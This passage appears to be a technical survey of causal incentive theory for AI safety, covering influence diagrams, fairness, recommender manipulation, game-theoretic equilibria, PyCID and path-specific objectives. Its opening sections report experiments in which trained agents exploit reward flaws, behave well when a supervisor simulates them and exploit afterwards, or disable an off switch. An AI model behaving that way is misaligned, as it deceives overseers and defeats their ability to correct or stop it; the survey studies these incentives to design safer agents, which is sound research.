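One experiment has three states. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10 percent of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function that adds 1 to either reward. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

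The four algorithms learned three different strategies, each of them in all 100 training runs. The last column follows from the rewards:

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

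An honest agent would choose reality and complete the task, for an expected reward of 1.8. Q-learning does much worse because it never learns that its own behavior leads to the intervention. When the supervisor aborts the task, the algorithm assigns the −3 to the action "abort" and continues to value exploiting at 3. Empirical Sarsa learns that choosing reality usually leads to an abort, so it stays in the simulation, where nobody checks its behavior. Evolution strategies find the policy that behaves well under inspection and exploits the flaw afterwards.

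Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the most desirable of the four, since their behavior makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. This is fair as long as someone is watching, but an agent that ignores interventions hasn't learned to avoid whatever provoked them. If the supervisor left after training, the Q-learning agent would keep exploiting the flaw and would receive the reward of 3 because no one would intervene.

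Ignoring modifications has another cost, which the whisky grid makes visible. There the agent can drink a flask of whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random and it struggles to reach the goal. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller version of this grid and a slightly altered off-switch grid:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
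| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm handles both the off switch and the whisky correctly, because each either accounts for changes to its future actions or doesn't. (Virtual Sarsa's off-switch result is slightly uncertain because individual runs fluctuated between strategies.) In simple cases, designers can work around this limitation by recording the action the agent intended and treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment. Q-learning would then avoid the whisky and still leave the off switch alone. This approach requires designers to know in advance which changes the agent should resist, and it fails if the modification depends on the agent's whole policy, as it does with the simulating supervisor.

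The convergence proofs cover Q-learning and the two forms of Sarsa when they store a separate value for every action in every state. In an additional experiment, REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, behaved differently from all four algorithms. Langlois and Everitt left the analysis of REINFORCE to future work.

### Opportunities that the experimenters supplied

In all these environments, the experimenters decided how the agent could tamper. REALab comes closest to an open-ended test, because its agents have to discover that moving a block changes the feedback, and one of them found a technique that fooled the detector. But the experimenters still designed the registers and placed them within the agents' reach. In the situation Anthropic calls reward tampering, a language model has access to its own training code and may have many more ways to tamper, including some that its designers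 haven't noticed.

The agents in these experiments learned to tamper by trial and error. Turner's disagreement with the incentive analysis is about agents that understand their reward program but have never changed it, so the experiments can't settle that disagreement. They also didn't include current-RF optimization or the uninfluenceable learning designs, so they provide no direct evidence about how well those work.

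The experiments expose a difficulty in applying influence diagrams to real algorithms. A diagram needs a utility node, and the natural choice is the reward the agent receives. On the task with the simulating supervisor, that choice correctly predicts the behavior of evolution strategies but not of Q-learning, although both train on the same rewards. Langlois and Everitt therefore draw different diagrams for different algorithms, based on each algorithm's implicit assumptions about the world. In the diagram for Q-learning, the supervisor's intervention has no effect on the agent's actions.

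## The general theory of incentives, 2020–2021

A diagram can correctly represent what an agent maximizes and still mislead readers about what the agent will do. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues argued that the 2019 definitions overstate the incentives that shape an agent's policy. By those definitions, a chess program has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation because it would gain from being able to cause one, even though it can't and the incentive never affects a move. A pilot likewise has an observation incentive for the plane's altitude even if the altimeter is broken beyond repair. The paper proposed two concepts, one for variables that the agent's decision can influence and one for variables that can influence the decision.

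A year later, Everitt and colleagues combined the 2019 and 2020 concepts in *Agent Incentives*. They used the traditional names from decision analysis, value of information and value of control, for the 2019 concepts. From the 2020 paper, they kept the response incentive and renamed the control incentive the instrumental control incentive.

### Functions instead of probabilities

In the 2019 work, each node in an influence diagram had a probability distribution that depended on the node's parents. These distributions are enough to predict the effects of an intervention. But the new definitions compare what happens with what would have happened in the same circumstances, and the distributions alone don't determine that.

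Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), uses a lawn to illustrate the problem. To alter its numbers slightly, suppose the grass is healthy 90 percent of the time with the sprinkler on and 10 percent of the time with it off. Perhaps 90 percent of lawns need the sprinkler and it ruins the other 10 percent. Or perhaps 80 percent need it, 10 percent are healthy with or without it, and 10 percent die regardless. Experiments with the sprinkler would give the same results in both cases. But if a lawn is healthy with the sprinkler on, the chance that it would also have been healthy with it off is zero in the first case and one in nine in the second.

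To answer such questions, the group replaced the probability distributions with functions. A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), is a tuple ⟨G, E, F, P⟩:

- G is a causal influence diagram in which every variable has finitely many possible values.
- E contains one random input for each variable.
- F contains a function for each variable except the decision, which computes the variable from its parents and its random input.
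- P gives the probabilities of the random inputs, which are independent of one another.

The decision has no function until the agent chooses a policy, which computes the decision from the agent's observations and a random input. The values of all the random inputs, written ε, then determine everything that happens. The statistician Philip Dawid had proposed much the same model in 2002 under the name "functional influence diagram".

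Let X_d be the value that X would take if the decision were d and the random inputs stayed the same. The new theory also needs a nested counterfactual, U_{X_d}. This is the utility that would result if the agent made its actual decision but X took the value it would have had under d:

U_{X_d}(ε) = U_x(ε), where x = X_d(ε).

Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. The nested counterfactual is what the test results would be if the lecture were not online but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. It isolates the effect that goes through attendance.

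### Four questions about a variable

Each of the four concepts has a definition in terms of SCIMs and a test that needs only the diagram:

| Concept | Question about a variable X | Test on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it could observe X before deciding? | An active path connects X to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations |
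| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy react to some change in X? | A directed path leads from X to the decision after one deletes useless information links |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also choose how X behaves? | A directed path leads from X to a utility node after the same deletion |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision's influence on X make a difference to utility? | A directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node |

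A link is useless here if it comes from an observation that fails the value-of-information test. Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete, which means that a diagram passes a test if and only if at least one SCIM with that diagram has the corresponding incentive.

The soundness of the first test was well known. Completeness is harder to prove, because a variable can be informative about the utility without being worth knowing, like the step count when one diet is best for every user. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof in 1999 but showed only that the utility depends on the variable, which does not rule out such cases. Everitt and colleagues gave what they believe is the first correct proof. After their 2019 preprint appeared, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim proved the result independently in a 2020 paper, as did Lee and Bareinboim in another paper that year.

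The proof has to construct a SCIM in which the observation helps, however roundabout the path between it and the utility. As in the 2019 firmware example, the agent recovers what it needs by multiplying its observations. A simple case uses three fair coins A, B and C, each worth 1 or −1, and longer paths need more coins. The agent observes A, A × B and B × C. Its decision D is also 1 or −1, and its utility is C × D. The product of the three observations is C, so the agent can always get a utility of 1, whereas without A its expected utility is 0.

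The argument for value of control is similar. If the diagram fails the test, then however the agent changes the behavior of X, it has an optimal policy that ignores the useless observations. Under that policy X has no effect on the utility, so the agent could have got the same utility without the change. If the diagram passes, the example showing that control can have value depends on the path. When the path avoids the decision, X is 0 and each later variable on the path copies the one before it, so raising X to 1 raises the utility by 1. When the path runs through the decision, the example uses the coins, and X is a switch that erases the reading of A unless somebody turns it on.

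### Responding to a change

A policy responds to X if, for some value x and some setting ε of the random inputs, forcing X to be x would change the decision:

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that an intervention on X can change the agent's decision. The agent chooses its policy before the intervention and can't revise it afterwards. The agent is like a pilot who keeps reading the altimeter as usual after somebody has interfered with it, whereas a pilot who expected the interference might stop trusting the instrument.

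When an altimeter works, a path leads from the altitude to the reading and then to the pilot's decision. A broken altimeter removes the arrow from the altitude to the reading. The altitude still has value of information, because the pilot would like to know it, but it has no response incentive.

The test deletes useless links because an optimal agent never needs them. Any optimal policy will do just as well if each useless observation is replaced with some fixed value it might have had. The resulting policy can't respond to a variable that reaches the decision only through those observations. For the other direction, the proof uses the coin example again. If forcing X to be 0 erases the reading of A, the expected utility drops from 1 to 0. Since nothing else in the example has changed, the decision must have changed.

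Designers often want an AI system to have a response incentive, for instance so that it reacts when someone presses its shutdown button. But the concept covers any reaction to the button press, including disconnecting the button. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the graphical analysis can determine only whether an agent has an incentive to respond. They leave the appropriateness of the response to later work.

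### Predicting grades

In other cases a response is unwelcome. The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The system observes each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of the prediction. In this hypothetical population, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the quality of their education, and education influences the grade. Gender influences none of these.

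Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools. The stronger school takes 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other. Its students get high grades 80 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent at the weaker school. The best policy predicts a high grade for everyone from the stronger school and a low grade for everyone else, and is right 80 percent of the time.

This policy ignores gender, which has neither value of information nor a response incentive. Race has no value of information either, because it adds nothing once the system knows the school. But race does have a response incentive, because some applicants would have attended the other school if they had belonged to the other group, and the system would then have made a different prediction.

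Matt Kusner and colleagues had proposed a definition of fairness in 2017 that rules this out. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute such as race if

P(D_{a′} = d | pa, a) = P(D = d | pa, a)

for every decision d. Here pa is what the system observes about an applicant, a is the applicant's actual attribute, and a′ is any other value of it. Changing the attribute, along with everything that follows from it, must leave the probability of each decision the same. Kusner and colleagues had shown that a decision can be unfair in this sense only if the attribute is upstream of it. Both race and gender are upstream of the predicted grade, so their result allows a predictor to be unfair in either respect.

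Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on that attribute. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, and that policy is fair. Conversely, if some optimal policy is fair, it may still choose at random, so a change of attribute can alter a particular decision without altering the probabilities. The proof replaces each random choice with a fixed one from the same set of options. This gives an optimal policy that doesn't respond to the attribute, so there is no response incentive.

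Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the high school from the system. No useful path then leads from race to the prediction, and the response incentive disappears. With the numbers above, however, this reduces the system's accuracy to 50 percent. Half of all applicants get high grades, and knowing only their gender doesn't help the system predict which ones do.

Every policy now has the same accuracy in this case, so a policy that predicts high grades for women and low grades for men is optimal, though plainly unfair. The absence of a response incentive guarantees that at least one optimal policy is fair, but not that training will find it.

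Hiding the school also gives race value of information, which it lacked before. A system that could observe race would predict high grades for one group and low grades for the other, and be right 62 percent of the time. Everitt and colleagues treat this as an early warning, because the system would have an incentive to use any other input that turned out to be correlated with race.

Critics of counterfactual fairness object that it counts every influence of race as unfair, even one that passes through a reasonable ground for the decision. In 2020, Carey and colleagues suggested a more lenient test, under which a system has an incentive to be unfair only if the protected attribute has both an observation incentive and a response incentive. The original grade predictor passes this test because knowing an applicant's race would not help it.

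The predictor in the paper's own example, which estimates the risk of car accidents from people's addresses, would also pass the lenient test. Race influences where people live, and their address influences how many accidents get recorded but not how many happen. An accurate predictor of recorded accidents would therefore give people worse scores for living where more accidents get recorded. The 2021 paper does not repeat the proposal.

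### Control through the decision

There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d such that

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

for some set of observations pa that the agent might actually make. Both expectations assume that the agent follows the optimal policy. (The 2021 definition leaves out where d comes from. The 2020 version makes clear that one suitable d is enough.)

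The group later gave an explanation that is easier to picture, in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In Pearl's terms, the decision has a natural indirect effect on the utility through X.

The proof of the graphical test is the simplest of the four. If the decision can't influence X, X_d is the same as X. If X can't influence the utility, replacing X with X_d doesn't change the utility. Either way U_{X_d} = U, and there is no incentive. If a path does run from the decision through X to the utility, let the decision be 0 or 1 and let each variable on the path copy the one before it. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but the utility falls to 0 if X takes the value it would have had if the decision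 had been 0.

The chess program has an instrumental control incentive on the capture of its opponent's queen, because its moves can bring about the capture and the capture helps it win. It has no such incentive on the opponent's immediate resignation, which would be valuable to control but which its moves cannot cause.

### A recommender that polarizes its users

The other main example in *Agent Incentives* is the recommendation system whose posts affect a user's clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. Its designers want it to maximize clicks by matching the user's interests, without manipulating those opinions. The system chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. Every variable in the diagram except the posts may be valuable to control, but the choice of posts cannot change the user's original opinions. Only the clicks and the influenced opinions lie on a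 path from the decision to the utility.

A version with numbers shows what the definition measures. Suppose that political posts polarize the user and apolitical posts leave the user neutral. The click rate is

0.3 + 0.4 (if the user is polarized) + 0.1 (if the posts are political).

The table gives the click rate for every combination, including the two that never occur. The last column gives the value of a redesigned objective that leaves out the effect of opinion:

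| Posts | Opinion | Click rate | Redesigned objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | Neutral | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Political | Neutral | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Apolitical | Polarized | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Political | Polarized | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system that maximizes clicks shows political posts and gets a click rate of 0.8. The test for an incentive on the user's opinion keeps the political posts but gives the user the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced. The click rate drops to 0.4, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

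With these numbers, opinion has no value of control. Even if the system could set the user's opinion directly, it could do no better than 0.8, because the posts already polarize the user completely. Everitt and colleagues describe instrumental control incentives as a refinement of value of control. This is true of diagrams, since every diagram that allows an instrumental control incentive also allows value of control, but it isn't true of every model. Value of control measures what an agent would gain from additional control, so it is zero when the agent already has all the control it needs.

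The definition also requires only a difference in utility, which can be a loss. Suppose that political posts also tire the user, which lowers the click rate by 0.05. Without this effect, the system would get 0.8 instead of 0.75, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's tiredness. The system gains nothing from tiring the user, though, so "incentive" is a slightly misleading word for such cases.

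To protect the user's opinions, Everitt and colleagues propose that the system maximize the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of actual clicks. That model must not include the effect of posts the user has already seen, so its designers might train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. The diagram then has no path from the influenced opinions to the utility.

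In the example, this removes the opinion term, and the last column of the table applies. Political posts are worth 0.4 whether the user is neutral or polarized, so there is no longer an instrumental control incentive on opinion. But political posts are still the best choice, because apolitical ones are worth only 0.3. The system shows the same posts as before, and the user becomes just as polarized.

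The redesign changes the system's behavior only when the appeal of the posts and their effect on opinion favor different choices. If users liked political posts slightly less, so that the last term in the formula were −0.1, the original system would still choose them, for a click rate of 0.6. The redesigned system would switch to apolitical posts, which would be worth 0.3, compared with 0.2 for political posts. It no longer shows users posts they dislike in order to polarize them, but it will still show them polarizing posts that they enjoy.

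Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their concept disregards side effects. Carey and colleagues had similarly warned in 2020 that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because an incentive on the second can lead to the same decisions. In the example, choosing appealing posts has the same result as setting out to polarize the user.

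### Intent and impact in the later version

The group later expanded the 2020 preprint and retitled it *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. The expanded version, which adds Chris van Merwijk as an author, is a chapter of Carey's thesis. It still centers on response incentives and instrumental control incentives, but moves value of information and value of control to appendices.

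The definitions now apply to sets of variables. This matters if, for example, the university has two identical records of each applicant's school. An optimal policy can use either record and ignore the other, so neither has a response incentive by itself. But every optimal policy has to respond to the pair, so the pair has a response incentive under the new definition.

The main addition is the impact incentive, which covers the side effects that the earlier theory left out. It compares the agent's optimal policies with a baseline policy chosen by the analyst. Let W^π(ε) be the value of a variable W under policy π. For a measure of distance δ and a threshold c, there is an incentive to impact W if every optimal policy π satisfies

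E[δ(W^π(ε), W^b(ε))] > c,

where b is the baseline policy. The reason for the impact doesn't matter. For the redesigned recommender, let the baseline be apolitical posts, and let the distance be 1 between a polarized and a neutral opinion. The only optimal policy polarizes every user, so the expected distance is 1 and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below that. (As printed, the definition applies only to variables that the decision cannot influence. This must be a slip, because such variables could never meet it.)

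A diagram allows an impact incentive on W if the decision has a directed path to W and a directed path to some utility node, whether or not these are the same path. Because impact incentives include side effects, almost anything an agent can affect passes this graphical test. The test is therefore much less useful for ruling out harm than the test for instrumental control.

Researchers had proposed limiting side effects with an impact measure, which penalizes a variable's distance from its baseline value. A penalty of 0.2 for polarizing the user lowers the value of political posts to 0.2, while apolitical posts are worth 0.3, so the redesigned recommender chooses apolitical posts. The penalty also restores the instrumental control incentive on opinion, because the system now has a reason to keep the user neutral, but this incentive is presumably welcome. Carey suggests using an impact measure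 when designers know what state they want to preserve, and removing the incentive when they object only to deliberate manipulation and are content to let opinions drift. Later work generalized incentive removal as path-specific objectives.

The revised paper also connects instrumental control with intent. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner had defined intent by whether the agent would still prefer its policy if some outcomes were guaranteed. Carey calls this additive intent. An agent chose the better of two policies in order to influence a set of variables if giving those variables the values they would have had under the better policy makes the worse policy just as good, and no smaller set would do. Under subtractive intent, which is new, the test is whether the better policy becomes only as good as the worse one when it loses its influence on the variables. Both kinds of intent have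 the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive.

The two definitions of intention can still differ from the instrumental control incentive in a particular model. In the original recommender, apolitical posts with a polarized user give 0.7, short of 0.8. Political posts with a neutral user give 0.4, still above 0.3. By either definition, the system intends to influence clicks but not opinion. If the modeler adds a node for the direct appeal of the posts, opinion and appeal together account for the whole difference, and the system now intends to influence both. It seems odd that a system's intentions depend on whether someone has drawn that node. The instrumental control incentive on opinion is present in both diagrams.

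In the revised paper, the safer recommender now maximizes the clicks that the user would give after seeing "inert" posts, which don't change anyone's preferences. This avoids relying on a model that might have absorbed the effects of earlier posts, but nobody can observe how a user would have behaved after a different history. Carey notes that in 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues found assumptions under which one can infer such behavior from gradual shifts in what users do.

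### Limits of the single-decision theory

The same difficulty affects the analysis of incentives. In the recommender example, political posts always come with a polarized user. The system's data contain only click rates of 0.3 and 0.8, from which it can't determine how much of the difference is due to opinion. If posts affected clicks directly and opinion had no effect, the data would be identical, but there would be no instrumental control incentive on opinion. Everitt and colleagues make this point with a pair of diagrams that predict the same outcomes under every policy, though only the one with an arrow from X to the utility gives the right incentives.

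An experiment that changed users' opinions independently of their posts would settle the question in this simple case, where nothing is random. In general, no experiment can measure a nested counterfactual without further assumptions, because it combines two incompatible histories of the same person. The graphical tests require the diagram's arrows but not the numbers. Everitt and colleagues argue that this requirement is less of a problem for designers, who know many of the arrows because they chose the objective and the system's inputs. That is true of the path from clicks to reward, but less so of the path from posts to opinions. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* defends the requirement by arguing that incentives often can't be inferred from less causal information than a diagram contains.

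A diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. It looks the same whether polarizing users raises the click rate by 0.4 or by 0.0001. One can calculate the size of the effect from a full SCIM, as in the table above, but the theorems only cover whether it is zero. Standard diagrams also have trouble representing causal relationships that change over time.

All four concepts also refer to optimal policies, which training may not find. A grade predictor trained on a small sample may use gender because of an accidental pattern, although an optimal one would not. Turner's argument that training need not produce an agent that seeks reward also applies, since a system that isn't trying to maximize clicks may not have the incentives that its diagram allows.

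The last restriction is that the theory covers only a single decision. This is enough for a system that makes one prediction or recommendation at a time. For an agent that acts repeatedly, researchers can treat the choice of an entire policy as the decision, but then the diagram can't show which action an incentive belongs to. They can also analyze one action and hold the policies for the others fixed. But most of the definitions involve a hypothetical change in what the agent can observe or control, and an agent that knew of the change would probably adjust its other actions too.

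How one divides a system into decisions can also change the result. Carey gives the example of a Q-learning agent that acts over two time steps. If its utility is the reward, the next state lies on a path from its action to its utility, and the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on that state. One could instead treat the agent as only the part of the program that picks the action with the highest learned value. Its utility is then the learned value, which depends only on the present state and the action, so the agent's influence on the next state becomes a side effect. The program is the same in both cases and may influence the next state just as skillfully.

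## Several decisions, several agents and path-specific objectives

An agent that acts more than once can use an early action to change what it will know later. The single-decision theorems don't cover this, and their proofs can fail when there is a second decision. The proof that an observation can be valuable constructs a task that the agent can't do reliably without it. With two decisions, the agent may find a way to do well without the observation.

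Suppose a robot sees the result of a coin toss before each of two choices, and gets a reward of 1 if its second choice matches the result. Hiding the result until after the first choice doesn't reduce the reward the robot can get, because it can still see the result before the second. So this task can't be used to show that seeing the result before the first choice is ever valuable.

Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, solved the problem by making the agent's first choice determine what it can learn before the second. A simplified version of their construction uses two boxes, one labeled heads and the other tails, each containing a random 0 or 1. The robot first opens one box. It then names either box and states its digit. It scores one point if the digit is right and one point if the named box matches the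 coin.

If the robot sees the coin before it opens a box, it always scores 2. If it sees the coin only afterwards, it opens the wrong box half the time. When that happens, its best response is to name the matching box and guess the digit, which scores 1.5 on average. Its average when it sees the coin late is therefore 1.75, so seeing the coin early raises its average score by 0.25.

### Soluble diagrams and the missing Part II

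The 2022 theorem covers soluble diagrams, in which the agent can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. The box puzzle is soluble because the robot remembers the coin and the box it opened.

*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a simple example that is not soluble. An agent sees which side of a coin is up and chooses 0 or 1. It then has to name the side, but can observe only its first choice. It can succeed every time by using the first choice to record the side. To do so, it has to know whether 1 meant heads or tails, so the best rule for the second choice depends on the rule used for the first.

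To test for solubility, one arranges the decisions in some order D¹, …, Dⁿ and gives each decision Dⁱ an extra parent Πⁱ, which represents the rule the agent follows there. The diagram is soluble if there is an order in which, for every i,

Π^{<i} ⊥ U(Dⁱ) | Fa(Dⁱ).

Here Π^{<i} contains the rules for the decisions before Dⁱ, U(Dⁱ) contains the utility nodes downstream of Dⁱ, and Fa(Dⁱ) contains Dⁱ itself and everything the agent observes when making that decision. The symbol ⊥ means d-separated. An agent that remembers all its earlier decisions and observations always passes this test. An agent that forgets some of them can also pass if what it forgets no longer matters.

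In 2000, Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proposed a criterion for soluble diagrams. One deletes any information link that fails the single-decision test for value of information, and repeats this until every remaining link passes, since each deletion can make another link useless. The order of the deletions does not affect the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that the deleted links have no value. Van Merwijk and colleagues later proved the converse, that if a link from a chance node survives, some choice of probabilities makes the observation valuable. Their proof made this the first complete criterion for value of information with several decisions.

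The proof constructs a puzzle for each information link the argument depends on, and arranges the puzzles in a tree. Where two puzzles share a node, it makes separate copies so that the agent can't use one puzzle to solve the other. It then works backwards from the last decision to show that the agent has to solve each puzzle in the intended way.

The theorem excludes links from the agent's own earlier decisions. Suppose the utility depends on two decisions and the agent can observe the first when making the second. The link between them remains after the deletions, but it has no value because the agent can plan both decisions in advance.

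For diagrams that aren't soluble, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim proposed a more powerful criterion in 2020. Carey and colleagues proved that one of its conditions is necessary for a wide class of diagrams, including the one with the note. It remained an open question whether the whole criterion is complete.

The group had planned to deal with several decisions much earlier. Its first paper on influence diagrams, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), was subtitled "Single Action Settings". No Part II appears on the Causal Incentives Working Group's list of papers. In 2021, Fox and colleagues cited a forthcoming paper by van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt on techniques for analyzing multi-decision diagrams, which presumably became the 2022 paper. The 2022 paper is the closest thing to a Part II, but it covers only value of information and leaves value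 of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives to future work.

### Games as diagrams

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had extended influence diagrams to several agents in the early 2000s. In a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, each agent has its own decision and utility nodes. Game theorists more often draw a game as a tree that branches at every move and chance event. A MAID needs only one node for each variable, so it can be exponentially smaller than the tree, and it is never larger if its probabilities are stored efficiently.

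Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, illustrate the theory with two competing taxis. The first stops outside either an expensive hotel or a cheap one. The second sees where the first has stopped and then makes its own choice. Each pair below gives the payoff of the first taxi and then that of the second:

| | Second taxi at the expensive hotel | Second taxi at the cheap hotel |
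|---|---|---|
| First taxi at the expensive hotel | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| First taxi at the cheap hotel | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither taxi can do better by changing only its own policy. If the taxis don't randomize, this game has three:

- The second taxi always goes to the hotel that the first didn't choose, and the first goes to the expensive one.
- The second taxi always goes to the expensive hotel, so the first goes to the cheap one.
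- The second taxi always goes to the cheap hotel, so the first goes to the expensive one.

The second equilibrium depends on an empty threat by the second taxi to follow the first to the expensive hotel. If the first taxi did stop there, the second would get 2 by following it but 3 by going to the cheap hotel. The third equilibrium has a similar flaw, because if the first taxi stopped at the cheap hotel, the second would accept 1 when it could get 5. Reinhard Selten's subgame perfect equilibrium, introduced in 1965, requires an equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved separately, which rules out both of these and leaves only the first.

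Hammond and colleagues showed how to find these separately solvable parts, or subgames, in a MAID. Their method builds on Koller and Milch's idea of strategic relevance, which holds when an agent needs to know the policy at another decision to choose its own. To test for it, one gives the other decision an extra parent, as in the test for solubility, and checks whether that parent is d-connected to the agent's downstream utility, given the agent's decision and observations. The second taxi can see the first, so it doesn't need to know the first taxi's policy, but the first does need to know the second's. One can therefore solve the second taxi's decision, treat it as a chance node that follows the resulting rule, and then solve the first taxi's decision.

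A MAID can have subgames that the corresponding game tree lacks. Suppose a store sets a price according to its stock, and a customer who can't see the stock decides whether to buy. In the tree, the customer can't distinguish positions that differ only in stock, so those positions must stay together and the tree has no smaller subgame, even though stock doesn't affect the customer's utility. In the diagram, no arrow runs from the stock to the customer's utility, and the customer's decision is a subgame. Subgame perfection can then rule out an empty threat to buy only at a discount, which it can't do in the tree.

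When the agents move at the same time, there may be no smaller subgame in either representation, so Hammond and colleagues also adapted Selten's trembling hand equilibrium, in which each policy must still be a best response if the other agents occasionally make mistakes. Their example has two security agencies deciding whether to launch a cyberattack on each other. Suppose an agency loses 3 if only the other attacks and 1 if both attack, and otherwise gets 0. It is a Nash equilibrium for neither to attack, since attacking gains nothing. But if each has a 1 percent chance of attacking by mistake, the other loses 0.03 on average by holding back and only 0.01 by attacking, so the only trembling hand equilibrium is for both to attack.

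These results connect MAIDs to standard game theory, but they don't identify which variables each agent has an incentive to observe or control. Hammond and colleagues left that to later work.

### PyCID

PyCID, the Python library by Fox and colleagues, automates much of this analysis. A user enters a list of arrows and says which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. That is enough for the graphical tests. To calculate policies and utilities, the user also supplies the options for each decision and a function or probability distribution for every other node. In this example, based on the library's current documentation, S is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the agent observes S, and its utility is S times its decision D:

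```python
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID(
    [("S", "D"), ("S", "U"), ("D", "U")],
    decisions=["D"],
    utilities=["U"],
)
cid.add_cpds(
    S=pycid.discrete_uniform([-1, 1]),
    D=[-1, 1],
    U=lambda S, D: S * D,
)
cid.solve()
pycid.admits_voi(cid, "D", "S")
```

The call to `solve` finds the best rule, which is to copy S and gives an expected utility of 1. Without seeing S, the agent would average 0. The last line checks whether the diagram allows S to have value of information, and it does.

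For games, the user also assigns each decision and utility node to an agent. Given the taxi game, the library finds all three equilibria and identifies the subgame perfect one. It can also calculate the effects of interventions and generate random diagrams, which are useful for finding counterexamples to a conjecture.

Van Merwijk and colleagues added their multi-decision criterion to PyCID, but the documentation still describes the library's incentive analysis as being for single-decision diagrams. Version 0.8 reorganized the functions for finding equilibria, so some of the code printed in the 2021 paper no longer runs. As of August 2025, PyCID's code had last been changed in September 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

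### Holding a delicate variable at a baseline

The theory of instrumental control incentives also led to a training method. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), the designer first marks part of the environment as delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The paper's examples include people's political beliefs, the program that computes the agent's reward, and the price of an asset, which it may be illegal to influence deliberately.

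The designer then trains the agent as if its actions had no effect on the delicate variable, Z. Instead of expected utility, the agent maximizes

E[U_{π, a, Z_ā}].

Here a is the action under consideration, ā is a default action, and π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. The agent is rewarded for what a achieves other than through Z, which is held at Z_ā, the value it would have had under the default action. The same kind of nested counterfactual defines an instrumental control incentive. In the diagram, this amounts to deleting every path from the action to Z, which removes the incentive to control Z.

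In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way runs beside a river, and a person is blocking it:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward of 1, episode ends | Reward of 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, no reward | Nothing happens |

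A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a reward of 10. If the person's position is the delicate variable and is held at its current value, the agent judges every plan as if the person will stay on the path. Pushing then appears useless, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, that value changes and the agent takes the short way. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

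Designers can set the baseline by predicting how Z would develop under a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how it normally changes, or freezing it at its present value. The baseline must not depend on the action the agent is now choosing. Beyond a single time step, designers can't determine the true path-specific effect from experiments alone, though they can calculate it in a simulation. A bad estimate doesn't restore the incentive, but it may lead the agent to choose worse actions.

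Several earlier designs are versions of this method. Current-RF optimization freezes the reward function, and the counterfactual approach to reward learning uses a safe policy as its baseline. Decoupled approval instead uses a separate random draw from the agent's own policy.

The main weakness is that the agent becomes indifferent to the delicate variable and may still damage it. Suppose the agent in the example could also run the long way, knocking the person into the river as it passes, for a reward of 1.1. The agent calculates as if the person stays on the path, so it values running at 1.1 and walking at 1, and chooses to run.

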